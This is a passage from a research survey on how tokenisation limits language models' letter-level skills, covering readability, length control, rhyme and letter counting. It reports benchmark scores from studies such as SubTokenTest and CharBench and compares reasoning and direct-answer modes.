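The best formula on all three English collections was average sentence length, which does not involve letters. It scored high on Newsela partly because editors rewrote the articles for lower grades largely by shortening sentences. The differences on OneStopEnglish and WeeBit may be noise. When Thieffry and Martinc ran the same set-up twice on OneStopEnglish, the correlation changed by 0.122, more than either difference. The only clear differences are on Newsela, where the formula did better, and on the Slovene textbooks, where the model did better.

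Reasoning helped only models trained to do it. Turning on their reasoning mode, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, raised the correlation by 0.136 on average. Asking other models to explain themselves first raised it by 0.006.

Writing at a given reading level is harder than judging a text's level, because the target is a number that depends on syllables and word lengths. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to answer patients' health questions at a requested Flesch–Kincaid grade, and most missed the requested grade.

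In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked models for passages at five reading levels, from grades 6–8 up to grades 14–20, and scored each passage with the average of four readability formulas. With a single prompt, gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash each landed in the right band 31.6 per cent of the time, and grok-4.1-fast 21.1 per cent. Since the bands do not overlap, a model that always wrote at the same level would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

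When a program measured the text and sent it back for small edits until it fitted, success rose to between 92.5 and 98.8 per cent. These runs began from a finished passage and used a slightly different set of models, so the comparison is not quite fair. The program also used the same formulas that Zhou and colleagues used for scoring, so the result is weak evidence that the texts became easier for people to read. Tokenisation probably explains only part of the failure with a single prompt, because a human writer would also struggle to score within a formula's target range without calculating it.

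### Writing to a set length

Keeping to a word limit does not depend on letters, since a model can count words without seeing their spelling. Models still miss word limits because they have to keep count while writing.

Zhou and colleagues asked for passages of 300 and 600 words, and the results were off by 7.5 to 11.9 per cent on average, or 45 to 71 words for a 600-word passage. A plain prompt would probably do worse. In pilot runs the models tended to write too little, especially when the text had to be simple, so the program requested up to 40 per cent more words than the target. It also retried whenever a passage was more than 10 per cent too short or 20 per cent too long, averaging about two attempts per passage.

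*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested whether models can estimate the length of their own output. In two Qwen3 models and LLaMA-3.1-8B, the errors grew with the length of the text, whether measured in tokens, words or sentences. LLaMA estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. This suggests that models miss a target length partly because they misjudge how much they have written.

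Keeping a text message or headline within a character limit requires the length of every word and a running total. Near misses are less useful here, since a headline that is two characters too long does not fit. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that even the strongest models struggle with strict limits under ordinary prompts, and that its own prompts, which use countdown markers, did far better. It tested word limits in English and character limits in Chinese, where a character is often a whole syllable, so it is unclear how well the method would work for English letters.

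### Choosing words by their letters

Psychologists who study reading often need lists of words that differ in one respect and match in all others. They almost always match length, because longer words tend to take longer to read. If two lists should contain only six-letter words but one includes a few eight-letter words, a difference in reading time may come from word length rather than the property under study.

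*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes a typical design. In one of the two experiments it draws on, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word next to two invented ones and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning. The invented words in each trial matched in length and in Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Software handled each part of the selection, with the program Wuggy producing letter strings that look like possible Italian words and word vectors measuring their closeness in meaning.

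Language models could help with the part that concerns meaning. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models, cites evidence that their estimates of how predictable a word is are more informative than people's sentence completions. It also warns that model ratings are not automatically valid substitutes for human ones. A search found no tests of how well models build letter-matched lists. The task depends on judging word length, letter presence and letter position, so the most likely result is a list that is mostly right, with a few errors that a researcher can easily overlook.

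Word games need the same abilities. A crossword answer must have the right length and the right letters in certain squares, and an anagram must use each letter as often as the original. A model can find a word that fits a crossword clue but has one letter too many.

### Rhyme, syllables and alliteration

A model that could see every letter would still need to know how words sound to analyse patterns such as rhyme, because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. Two words rhyme if they share the stressed vowel and every sound after it. Liao and Shi (2026) point out in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* that *night* and *kite* therefore rhyme, while *cough* and *tough* do not.

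Liao and Shi used probes to test whether letters help models recognise rhymes. They took 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming word pairs, leaving out rhymes that share their last three letters, and fed the words to open models either normally or split with slashes, as in *b/o/y*. Splitting raised the best probe accuracy from 66.2 to 79.1 per cent for GPT-2 and from 79.8 to 85.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. But when they asked models directly whether two words rhyme, adding slashes did not reliably improve the answers.

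One study measured how far a tokeniser's splits depart from syllable boundaries. The word *musical* has six places where a split could occur. Its syllables are *mu-si-cal*, so the split *mus + ical* misses two boundaries and adds a false one, making three errors in six places, or a distance of 0.5. Where tokens and syllables coincided, a probe of Llama-3.1-8B explained up to 94 per cent of the variation in syllable counts. Where the distance exceeded 0.25, the probe explained at most 79 per cent.

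This comparison exaggerates what the model knows about sound. When every token is a syllable, the probe can get the syllable count right just by detecting how many tokens the word has. In BERT, an older model, the probe scored almost perfectly on such words at the embedding layer, before the later layers had processed them. The result still shows that syllable counts are less reliable when the tokeniser splits a word at places other than syllable boundaries, and users can't see where those splits fall.

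Current models also do poorly at finding rhymes in poems. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested three models on marking rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best in Czech, French, Russian and Slovenian, but no model in any language came close to RhymeTagger, a program built for the purpose. Models sometimes imposed a familiar pattern on the poem. For example, a model treated ballad stanzas, in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme, as rhyming couplets, and so paired words that do not rhyme.

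In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) found that Claude 3.7 identified modern Greek rhymes correctly 40 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 reached 54 per cent, but only when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

People also make mistakes with rhyme. *P-CoT* (2025) reports human scores of 86.4 for common words and 60.4 for rare ones on a benchmark that asks for words that rhyme with a given word.

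Alliteration is probably the easiest of these tasks, because it depends only on the first sound, and Hiraoka and Inui found that models know first letters best. The exceptions are words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as *knee*, which alliterates with *nose*, not *kite*.

### Correcting errors and matching names

Although a misspelling is an error in letters, a model can correct *recieve* without working out which letters are in the wrong order. It only needs to recognise from the context which word the writer meant, and then write that word normally. This reliance on context also leads to the typical failure, which is replacing an unusual but correct word with a common one.

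The recent figures for spelling correction are for Chinese, and a search found no comparable ones for English. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) scored systems by F1, which penalises both missed errors and wrong changes. On one standard test, the large language model Baichuan2 scored 61.0 for whole sentences and a small specialised model scored 75.2. Combining the two gave 79.6 and cut the rate of changes to correct text from 8.3 to 4.1 per cent. Larger models of the same family did not reliably do better.

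*CEC-Zero* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did better on text from customer-service chats, but scored 6.4 points below the 91.8 of a 32-billion-parameter model trained for the task. One kind of error in that test splits a character into its visual parts, so that 联 becomes 耳关. Text files don't record what characters look like, so a model that reads single characters or bytes would face the same difficulty. The Chinese results are therefore weak evidence of how far tokenisation harms spelling correction in English.

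Scanned text contains similar errors, in which one character replaces another that looks like it. Context usually shows what the word should be, at least in ordinary prose.

*Anderson* and *Andersen* may be two people or one person whose name was mistyped, and the meanings of the names don't show which. Comparing them requires looking at the letters and their positions. A model may treat the two names as the same, or "correct" one to the other without mentioning it.

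### Exact editing and layout

The widest test of such practical tasks is *SubTokenTest*, presented at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. It consists of ten tasks with 1,700 items in total, which its developers designed to need little reasoning beyond the handling of characters. They ran nine models, among them GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ten tasks are:

- Keystrokes. The model writes out how a word appears as someone types it (*p, pe, per* and so on), or restores a text from a typing log that includes backspaces.
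- Ciphers. It translates text into and out of Morse code and a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.
- Biological sequences. It writes the complementary strand of a DNA or RNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and so on, or converts between two ways of writing proteins.
- Text clean-up. It restores text in which look-alike characters have replaced some letters.
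- Digit masking. It hides part of each phone, credit card and identity number, so that +1 89218772549 becomes +1 892\*\*\*\*2549.
- Aligned tables. It sets out data as a table whose columns line up.
- Trees. It answers questions about a branching diagram drawn with slashes.
- Maps. It locates objects on a grid in which each character is an object.
- Gomoku. It reads a board of the game five-in-a-row, written as rows of letters, and says who has won.
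- Pattern differences. It finds every character that differs between two nearly identical grids of symbols.

The next table lists the abilities that *SubTokenTest* assigns to each task, the scores, and the average number of tokens the model wrote per answer. Most scores are exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to the correct one. For tables, the score is the share that line up as required, and for pattern differences it is an F1 score from 0 to 100.

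| Task | Abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes, writing out | Spelling | 90 | 99 | 22 (both parts) | 1,011 (both parts) |
| Keystrokes, restoring | Rebuilding | 0 | 100 | | |
| Ciphers | Spelling, rebuilding, substitution | 25 | 40 | 554 | 10,103 |
| Biological sequences | Substitution | 32 | 97 | 55 | 2,358 |
| Text clean-up | Rebuilding, substitution | 79 | 91 | 328 | 7,694 |
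| Digit masking | Position, substitution, length | 59 | 98 | 239 | 2,579 |
| Aligned tables | Counting, position, length | 21 | 36 | 418 | 9,981 |
| Trees, structure | Position, length | 43 | 96 | 90 (both parts) | 1,409 (both parts) |
| Trees, path | Position, length | 27 | 97 | | |
| Maps (Sokoban game) | Counting, position, length | 48 | 98 | 44 | 891 |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | Counting, position, length | 34 | 94 | 472 | 11,618 |
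| Pattern differences | Position, length | 4 | 98 | 79 | 6,624 |

GPT-4 mostly answered directly, with no intermediate text, while GPT-5 reasoned first. The keystroke results show the effect of this most clearly. To write out how *perfect* appears as someone types it, a model spells a common word once and can build each step from the one it has just written. To restore a text from a log such as *wrod*, three backspaces, *ord*, it must keep track of a changing string that never appears in the log. GPT-4 restored none of the texts and GPT-5 restored all of them.

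The paper's example of a typing log contains a mistake. Applying the backspaces gives *risinngchixna*, but the printed answer is *risingchina*. The answers used for scoring are probably correct, because GPT-5 matched all of them.

Digit masking shows that only part of a task may depend on letters. *SubTokenTest* also scored whether the models masked the right numbers, regardless of which digits they hid, and GPT-4's F1 score was 0.92. It nearly always recognised the numbers to mask, but it got at least one detail wrong in four texts out of ten. In one published example it handled the phone and credit card numbers correctly, but left four or five final digits visible in all five identity numbers, where the rule allowed two. The paper counts this as a tokenisation error, but the model may instead have mixed up the rules, because the credit card rule allows four final digits.

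GPT-4 scored 79 per cent on text clean-up and 32 per cent on biological sequences, which is consistent with the difference between words and names. A model can use the meaning of a damaged sentence to help restore it, but a DNA string has no such meaning, so a model that loses track of its position in one cannot recover from context.

Ciphers were one of two tasks that stayed hard for GPT-5. It got only 40 per cent exactly right, but its average similarity to the correct answer was 0.96. Similarity here is one minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer string, so a 200-character text with a score of 0.96 has eight errors. That is accurate enough to convey the gist of a message but not to recover a password, where every character must be correct.

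Aligning a table's columns requires working out the length of every entry and then adding exactly the right number of spaces, which tokenisers often merge into one token. GPT-5 aligned 36 per cent of tables correctly. It also copied 66 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 95 per cent for GPT-4. The alignment score is a weak measure by itself, because a model with seven billion parameters scored 57 per cent on it while getting only a fifth of the cell contents right.

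### What reasoning costs

GPT-5 wrote between 11 and 84 times as many tokens as GPT-4 on these tasks. This hardly matters for a single question, but masking digits in 10,000 customer records, at the average of 2,579 tokens each, takes about 26 million tokens, most of them used to work out which digits to hide.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between their scores does not show how much reasoning contributed. The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that lets the user choose how much it reasons, come closer to that:

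| Task | Low setting | High setting | Tokens, low | Tokens, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit masking | 86 | 88 | 895 | 3,563 |
| Biological sequences | 86 | 98 | 1,447 | 3,768 |
| Text clean-up | 20 | 47 | 619 | 3,325 |
| Ciphers | 14 | 38 | 3,404 | 24,118 |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 42 | 97 | 2,310 | 15,259 |

On digit masking, using four times the tokens improved the score by two points. On diagonal lines in Gomoku, using more than six times the tokens took the model from mostly wrong to almost perfect. The size of the gain is hard to predict from the abilities a task requires, so anyone planning a large job should try both settings on a sample first.

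More reasoning can also make answers worse. *SubTokenTest* tested this on biological sequences 20 units long, using a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The experimenters fixed the length of its reasoning at values from 256 to 16,384 tokens, inserting the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early and cutting it off if it ran over. Similarity to the correct answer rose between 256 and 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell. The model used the extra tokens to check its work at moderate budgets, but began to introduce mistakes at large ones.

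This result comes from one small model on one task, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished may cause errors it would not otherwise make. Larger models also overthink. DeepSeek-R1 used over 12,000 tokens in one example to break up a simple row of a Gomoku board. It still scored 81 per cent on diagonal lines, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, scored 30 per cent.

The small model Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero or close to it on most of the editing tasks, and a version trained to reason usually did worse. Formatting may partly explain this, because answers without the required markers around them were counted as wrong.

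### The tasks sorted

The ratings below assume a strong general model from 2025 or 2026. Those for word lists, word games, names, alliteration and measuring form are estimates based on the abilities involved, not direct tests. In each case, a short program can do the letter-level part.

| Task family | Ability needed | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, sentiment, summary | None | Tokenisation matters little |
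| Judging how hard a text is to read | Almost none | Moderate; roughly level with formulas in English |
| Word lengths, letter frequencies, readability formulas, letter-based stylometry | Length, counting; syllables for some formulas | High for whole texts, because errors add up |
| Writing at a set reading level | Length, syllables | High; 21 to 32 per cent success with one prompt |
| Writing to a word limit | Counting words, not letters | Moderate; off by roughly a tenth |
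| Writing to a character limit | Length, counting | High if the limit is strict |
| Word lists for experiments, word games | Length, presence, position, counting | Moderate for one word, high for a flawless list |
| Alliteration | First letter, pronunciation | Low |
| Rhyme, syllable counts | Spelling, pronunciation | High, even with reasoning |
| Spelling correction, text clean-up | Rebuilding, substitution | Low to moderate in ordinary prose, with a risk of overcorrection |
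| Matching near-identical names | Spelling, position | High for a direct answer, lower in reasoning mode |
| Digit masking, DNA strings | Position, length, substitution | High for a direct answer, low in reasoning mode |
| Ciphers | Spelling, rebuilding, substitution | High if every character must be right |
| Aligned tables | Length, counting, position | High, even with reasoning |

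## Measured accuracy on word length, letter presence, counts and positions

Questions about the same word can differ widely in difficulty. Open models from 2026 with around 30 billion parameters almost always correctly identify whether a word contains a given letter. In one benchmark of direct answers, GPT-4o was the best of seven models but still gave the wrong position for a letter in a word more than a third of the time.

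### The benchmarks

Efrat, Honovich and Levy released an early collection of such questions, LMentry, in 2022. Its tasks, such as giving the first or last letter of a word or writing a word that contains a given letter, are trivial for people. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) objected in *CUTE* that a model can do well on these without knowing how words are spelled. It may learn first letters from alliteration and acronyms, and can then answer a request for a word containing b with a word that begins with b.

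Their own benchmark mostly tests tasks that depend on every letter, such as spelling a word out. It uses the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters and shows the model four worked examples. Most of the letter tasks have a counterpart on whole words. For example, one task is to say whether a word contains a given letter, and its counterpart is to say whether a sentence contains a given word. A model that passes the word version but fails the letter version has understood the instruction but can't apply it to letters.

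Most of the numbers below come from four later studies. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 random words. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is a benchmark about a hundred times larger than earlier ones, with questions on counts and positions. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questions to models and to people.

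| Study | Strongest models tested | Material | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edman and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, Command-R+ | Frequent English words | Direct, after four examples |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Random English words | Direct, a list of letter counts |
| Uzan and Pinter | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B | 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters | Direct, a number only |
| Larni and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma4-31B | Dictionary words and random strings | Direct and in reasoning mode |
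| Zhao and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | English, Chinese and Korean | Free text with a marked answer |

The newest closed models in the table date from 2025, and Larni and colleagues tested only open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The scores therefore don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, and it's worth running a small test on one of those before using it.

### Word length

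Larni and colleagues asked for the length of 200 words from a dictionary list, which includes rarities such as *osphresiology*, and of 200 random strings with a similar spread of lengths. These are the percentages of exactly correct direct answers after four worked examples:

| Model | English words | Random strings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
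| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 94.5 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rises with model size from 70 to 96 per cent. Much of that rise comes from the random strings. On English words, accuracy rises from 75.5 to 91.5 per cent, so the largest of the three models still gets about one word in twelve wrong. Worked examples can also improve accuracy. Gemma4-31B in its reasoning mode scored 87.8 per cent with no examples and 96.2 per cent with four.

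The errors are small. Gemma4-31B gave the length of *undeclared* as 11 instead of 10, and *verisimilarly* as 14 instead of 13. Over all 200 English words, its answers were too high by 0.06 letters on average, and GPT-OSS-20B's were too low by 0.05. If a model measures each word separately, the average word length of a text should therefore come out nearly right. Small errors matter more in a word list matched for length.

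### Letter presence

Letter presence is the easiest of the letter questions. Larni and colleagues asked models whether a string contains a given letter, with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On English words, Qwen3.5-2B answered 77.5 per cent correctly, the 9-billion-parameter version 93.5 per cent and the 27-billion-parameter version 98.5 per cent. Five models in reasoning mode scored between 98 and 100 per cent.

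In 2024, Edman and colleagues found that open models did well when asked whether a sentence contained a given word but poorly when asked whether a word contained a given letter, even though the words were among the most common in English and most of the models could spell them.

When Fu and colleagues asked for all the letter counts of a word, the better models of that year already rarely listed a letter that the word doesn't contain, and their errors were in the counts.

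### Letter counts

Uzan and Pinter told each model to reply with the final number and no other text, so their scores are for direct answers. They asked four kinds of question:

- How many times does s appear in *mississippi*? (4)
- How many different characters does *balloon* have? (5)
- At what position is the first e in *cheese*, counting from 0? (2)
- At what position is the last n in *cinnamon*, counting from 0? (7)

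The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Count a letter | Different letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
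| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

The averages are those that Uzan and Pinter published, and they differ from the means of the rows by less than a point.

The average of 77 per cent for counting a letter probably overstates how well the models count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that habitually answers 1 will often be right. That habit didn't help in the balanced test by Datta and colleagues, where small models did little better than guessing. The CharBench results hint at the same habit. The much smaller Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B by ten points on this question, but its accuracy fell the most steeply of the seven models as the true count rose.

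Fu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model had to give the count of every letter in a word and a single wrong count made the whole word wrong. The prompt included *strawberry*, with three r's, as its worked example. GPT-4o, the best model, failed on 17 per cent of words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63 to 74 per cent. These rates look much worse than GPT-4o's 11 per cent error on CharBench, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. A word with six different letters needs six correct counts, so if the errors were independent, a model that got 83 per cent of such words right would get about 97 per cent of the individual letters right.

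Error rates rose sharply in all eight models when a letter occurred more than once, and most models could not reliably count a letter that occurred more than twice. Wrong answers were mostly too high when the true count was 1 and mostly too low when it was 2 or 3. Letters in a word like *banana* are therefore harder to count than those in a longer word without repeats.

Errors were almost unrelated to word frequency, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02 for every model. Models were more likely to make errors on common letters than on rare ones. Fu and colleagues explain this by repetition, since an e is more likely than a w to occur twice in a word.

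Counting the distinct letters in a word is much harder than counting one letter, and the score of 48 per cent may include some lucky answers. Several models did far better when few letters repeated. For three of them, the correlation between a correct answer and the share of distinct letters in the word was above 0.64. A model that replied with the word's length would produce this pattern, because it would be right exactly when no letter repeats.

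### Letter positions

Uzan and Pinter found that all seven models they tested were worse at locating a letter than at counting it. For six of them, the letter's last position was much harder to find than its first. The gap was 19 points for DeepSeek-V3 and only 1.5 for GPT-4o.

Some of the errors may come from how positions are numbered, since programmers count from 0 and most other people count from 1. A model that finds the right letter but counts from 1 gets no credit, so the scores can't be used to separate this mistake from a misplaced letter. When asked for a letter's last position, the models tended to give numbers that were too high. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also did better when the letter was near the end of the word. Both patterns would follow if the models were guessing a position near the end.

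Uzan and Pinter also measured how far the models' errors coincided. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was negligible for counting a letter and substantial for the last position. Much of that overlap follows from the error rates alone, so it need not mean that certain words are hard for every model. Two models that are each wrong on 80 per cent of questions, with unrelated errors, would overlap by 0.64 ÷ 0.96, or 67 per cent. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the overlap would be 11 per cent.

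Larni and colleagues ran the most extreme test of position. The model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must copy out exactly the text between them. With four examples, GPT-OSS-20B managed this in 6.75 per cent of cases, and no other model got above 0.5 per cent. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so the model had to keep an exact count over hundreds of tokens of different lengths. A person couldn't do this by eye either. When a model has to mark passages in a document, it is better to ask it to quote the passage and then find the position with a text search.

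### Comparing and changing strings

Larni and colleagues included three tasks that combine several letter-level skills. The scores below are for English words and random strings together, with four examples and with reasoning mode where the model has one.

| Model | Longest of several strings | Palindrome or not | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.5 | 99.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 98.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 |
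| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 99.8 | 85.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.5 | 88.6 | 29.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 69.0 | 88.2 | 34.2 |

Most of these models can pick the longest string in a list. Models that make mistakes when identifying palindromes, which read the same in both directions, like *level*, tend to answer no. Without examples, Qwen3.5-2B recognised 43 per cent of the English palindromes and correctly rejected 96.5 per cent of the other words. Half of the test strings were palindromes, so its overall score was about 70 per cent, which obscures how often it missed the words a user would be looking for.

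Scores varied most on edit distance, the Levenshtein distance that psychologists use to match words. GPT-OSS-20B reached 89 per cent and no other model exceeded 43. Larni and colleagues don't explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so much better. It ran only in reasoning mode, but four other models also reasoned and scored below 40. Wrong answers were typically within one or two of the true distance. A rough figure may be enough to decide whether *Anderson* and *Andersen* might be the same name, since the question is only whether the distance is small.

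Edman and colleagues tested something similar by asking which of two words is closer in spelling to a third. They chose pairs that a person could tell apart at a glance. Only Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models did clearly better than guessing. When asked instead which word was closer in meaning, all but one model scored between 76 and 93 per cent.

Edman and colleagues' editing tasks were to insert a letter after every occurrence of another, delete a letter, substitute one for another, and swap two. Models did all four better on the words of a sentence than on the letters of a word. The largest gap was 72.8 percentage points, for insertion by Command-R+. The same model deleted letters correctly 72 per cent of the time, on some of the most common words in English. Nearly all the models could easily spell a word out. Edman and colleagues concluded that models seem to contain information about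 how their tokens are spelled but can't use it to change text. Larger models did better, and GPT-5's scores on *SubTokenTest* suggest that greater size and reasoning have since solved much of the editing problem.

### What makes a string harder

Uzan and Pinter correlated each property of a word with whether the model's answer was right. The next table gives their coefficients for GPT-4o, with the square of each in brackets. The square is the share of the variation in correctness that the property accounts for.

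| Question | Word length | True answer | Tokens in the word | Length of the letter's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | −0.10 (1%) | −0.34 (12%) | 0.01 (0%) | |
| Different letters | −0.30 (9%) | −0.10 (1%) | −0.11 (1%) | |
| First position | −0.14 (2%) | −0.17 (3%) | 0.06 (0%) | −0.25 (6%) |
| Last position | −0.18 (3%) | −0.13 (2%) | 0.02 (0%) | −0.26 (7%) |

In counting tasks, accuracy depends most on the true count. In position tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy depends most on the length of the token that contains the letter. For example, the first y in a word is easier to find in a two-letter token than in an eight-letter one. The other models show the same tendencies less consistently. On average across the seven models, word length accounts for 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in three of the tasks and 15 per cent in the different-letters task.

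These shares are small, and no single property of a word predicts well whether a model will get it right. But they make the effects look weaker than they are, because an answer can only be right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 75 per cent of one half of the words right and 50 per cent of the other half. Most users would consider that a large difference, but the correlation is only 0.26 and its square is 7 per cent, about the same as for the length of the letter's token.

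The number of tokens in a word had almost no effect. Larni and colleagues appear to contradict this. When their models gave word lengths without examples or reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 per cent for one-token words to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more tokens. They treat this as evidence that tokenisation drives the errors.

Larni and colleagues grouped words by token count without holding word length constant, so their results don't show that the number of tokens causes the errors. Longer words have more tokens. At their benchmark's average of about 3.2 English letters per token, a six-token word would have around 19 letters, while their examples of one-token words are *getter* and *terminal*. The fall from 97.7 to 46.2 may only reflect the number of letters to count. CharBench limits this effect by using strings of 4 to 10 characters in equal proportions, but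 it has no question about word length, so the two benchmarks measure different things.

The random strings in SyntaxBench provide a better test. They are as long as the English words but split into more tokens, averaging 1.9 characters each instead of 3.2. If having more tokens made length harder to judge, models would do worse on the random strings. With four examples, every model above two billion parameters judged the length of random strings at least as well as that of English words, and usually better. Qwen3.5-2B was the exception. Larni and colleagues also point out that models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but this is weak evidence because those random strings are much shorter.

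Across all tasks, the difference between English and random strings was statistically significant in only 25 of 197 comparisons, and random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Edman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with random strings of consonants, which averaged 1.6 characters per token against 5.4 for their ordinary words. Models did at least as well on the random strings as on the words in every task except joining separate letters together, where they sometimes produced a real word instead, such as *conquer* for c q n r w.

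The two benchmarks' results are therefore consistent. Long words are harder, and among words of the same length, those with long tokens are harder than those with short ones. A word with many tokens is likely to be long, which lowers accuracy, but its tokens are short for a word of that length, which raises accuracy. In CharBench the two effects seem roughly to cancel, leaving a correlation near zero between token count and accuracy. Someone checking a word in a tokeniser tool should pay more attention to the length of its longest tokens than to the number of tokens.

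Fu and colleagues concluded that the main problem is counting, not tokenisation. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), and more strongly with the number of letters (0.40 to 0.59) and the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). Error rates were also similar for letters that occur twice in one token and letters that occur once in each of two tokens.

Their results show that adding up counts across tokens is not the main obstacle. Tokenisation could still cause errors, because a one-token word hides its letters just as a three-token word does. Xu and Ma tested this differently, by splitting the input into separate characters, and saw no noticeable improvement in counting. Uzan and Pinter object that such tests add separators, which make the input longer and unlike the text the model learned from. The odd format could then reduce accuracy enough to hide a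 gain from seeing the letters.

### When reasoning mode hurts

Reasoning mode usually costs more, and Larni and colleagues found that it doesn't always help. The clearest case is Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes:

| Worked examples | Direct answer | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four examples, the model recognised 77 per cent of the palindromes in reasoning mode, compared with 91 per cent without reasoning. It was right about nearly all the other strings in both modes. Larni and colleagues suggest that on tasks a model has almost mastered, reasoning text adds variation that does more harm than good. The examples may also have contributed to the drop. Reasoning helped when there were no examples, and each example paired a question with a bare answer, which could have led the model to shorten its reasoning. The experiment can't separate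 these explanations.

Reasoning raised the same model's accuracy on the length of English words from 96.5 per cent to 100. Across models, answers for English words of six or more tokens were right 75 per cent of the time with reasoning, against 46.2 per cent without it. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the small Qwen3.5 models, which are weak at this task, ran only without reasoning.

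Larni and colleagues also report that reasoning made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B. There is some doubt about this result, because they recorded an average of zero reasoning tokens for the model with reasoning switched on. Either the model did not reason or the software failed to record it. The software may have failed, because GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons, also shows zeros on some tasks.

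Reported reasoning-token use varies a lot with the task. DeepSeek-R1-32B used an average of 274 tokens to find the length of a string and 1,555 to find an edit distance, and it got 37.5 per cent of the edit distances right.

### How people do on the same questions

Few claims that a child could answer these questions are backed by measurements. Zhao and colleagues recruited three native speakers each of English, Chinese and Korean, all university-educated but not specialists, and gave them 200 questions from each of the benchmark's ten task types, five of which matter most here.

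| Task | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter or part of a character | 98.2 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 56.4 | 40.5 |
| Split a word into parts or join them | 97.6 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 85.9 | 48.9 | 42.7 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Count a given word in a text | 89.1 | 96.4 | 98.9 | 81.4 | 45.3 |
| Count words, or write a set number | 98.2 | 93.7 | 37.6 | 28.7 | 18.6 |
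| All ten tasks | 89.2 | 65.6 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 24.6 |

People did far better than the models on letters and parts of characters. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than people at counting how often a given word occurs in a text, probably because the people lost track. This fits the tokenisation explanation, since counting words doesn't depend on spelling.

The scores combine three languages, so they are only a rough guide to English. In the Chinese questions, "letters" are the visual components of characters, and in the Korean ones they are the letters within a syllable block. Across all the tasks, o3 scored 86.7 per cent in English, close to the English speakers' 91.5 per cent, but only 69.1 in Chinese and 67.8 in Korean. Its combined score of 75.5 for counting letters therefore probably understates its ability in English. The second-best model in English, DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.1 per cent.

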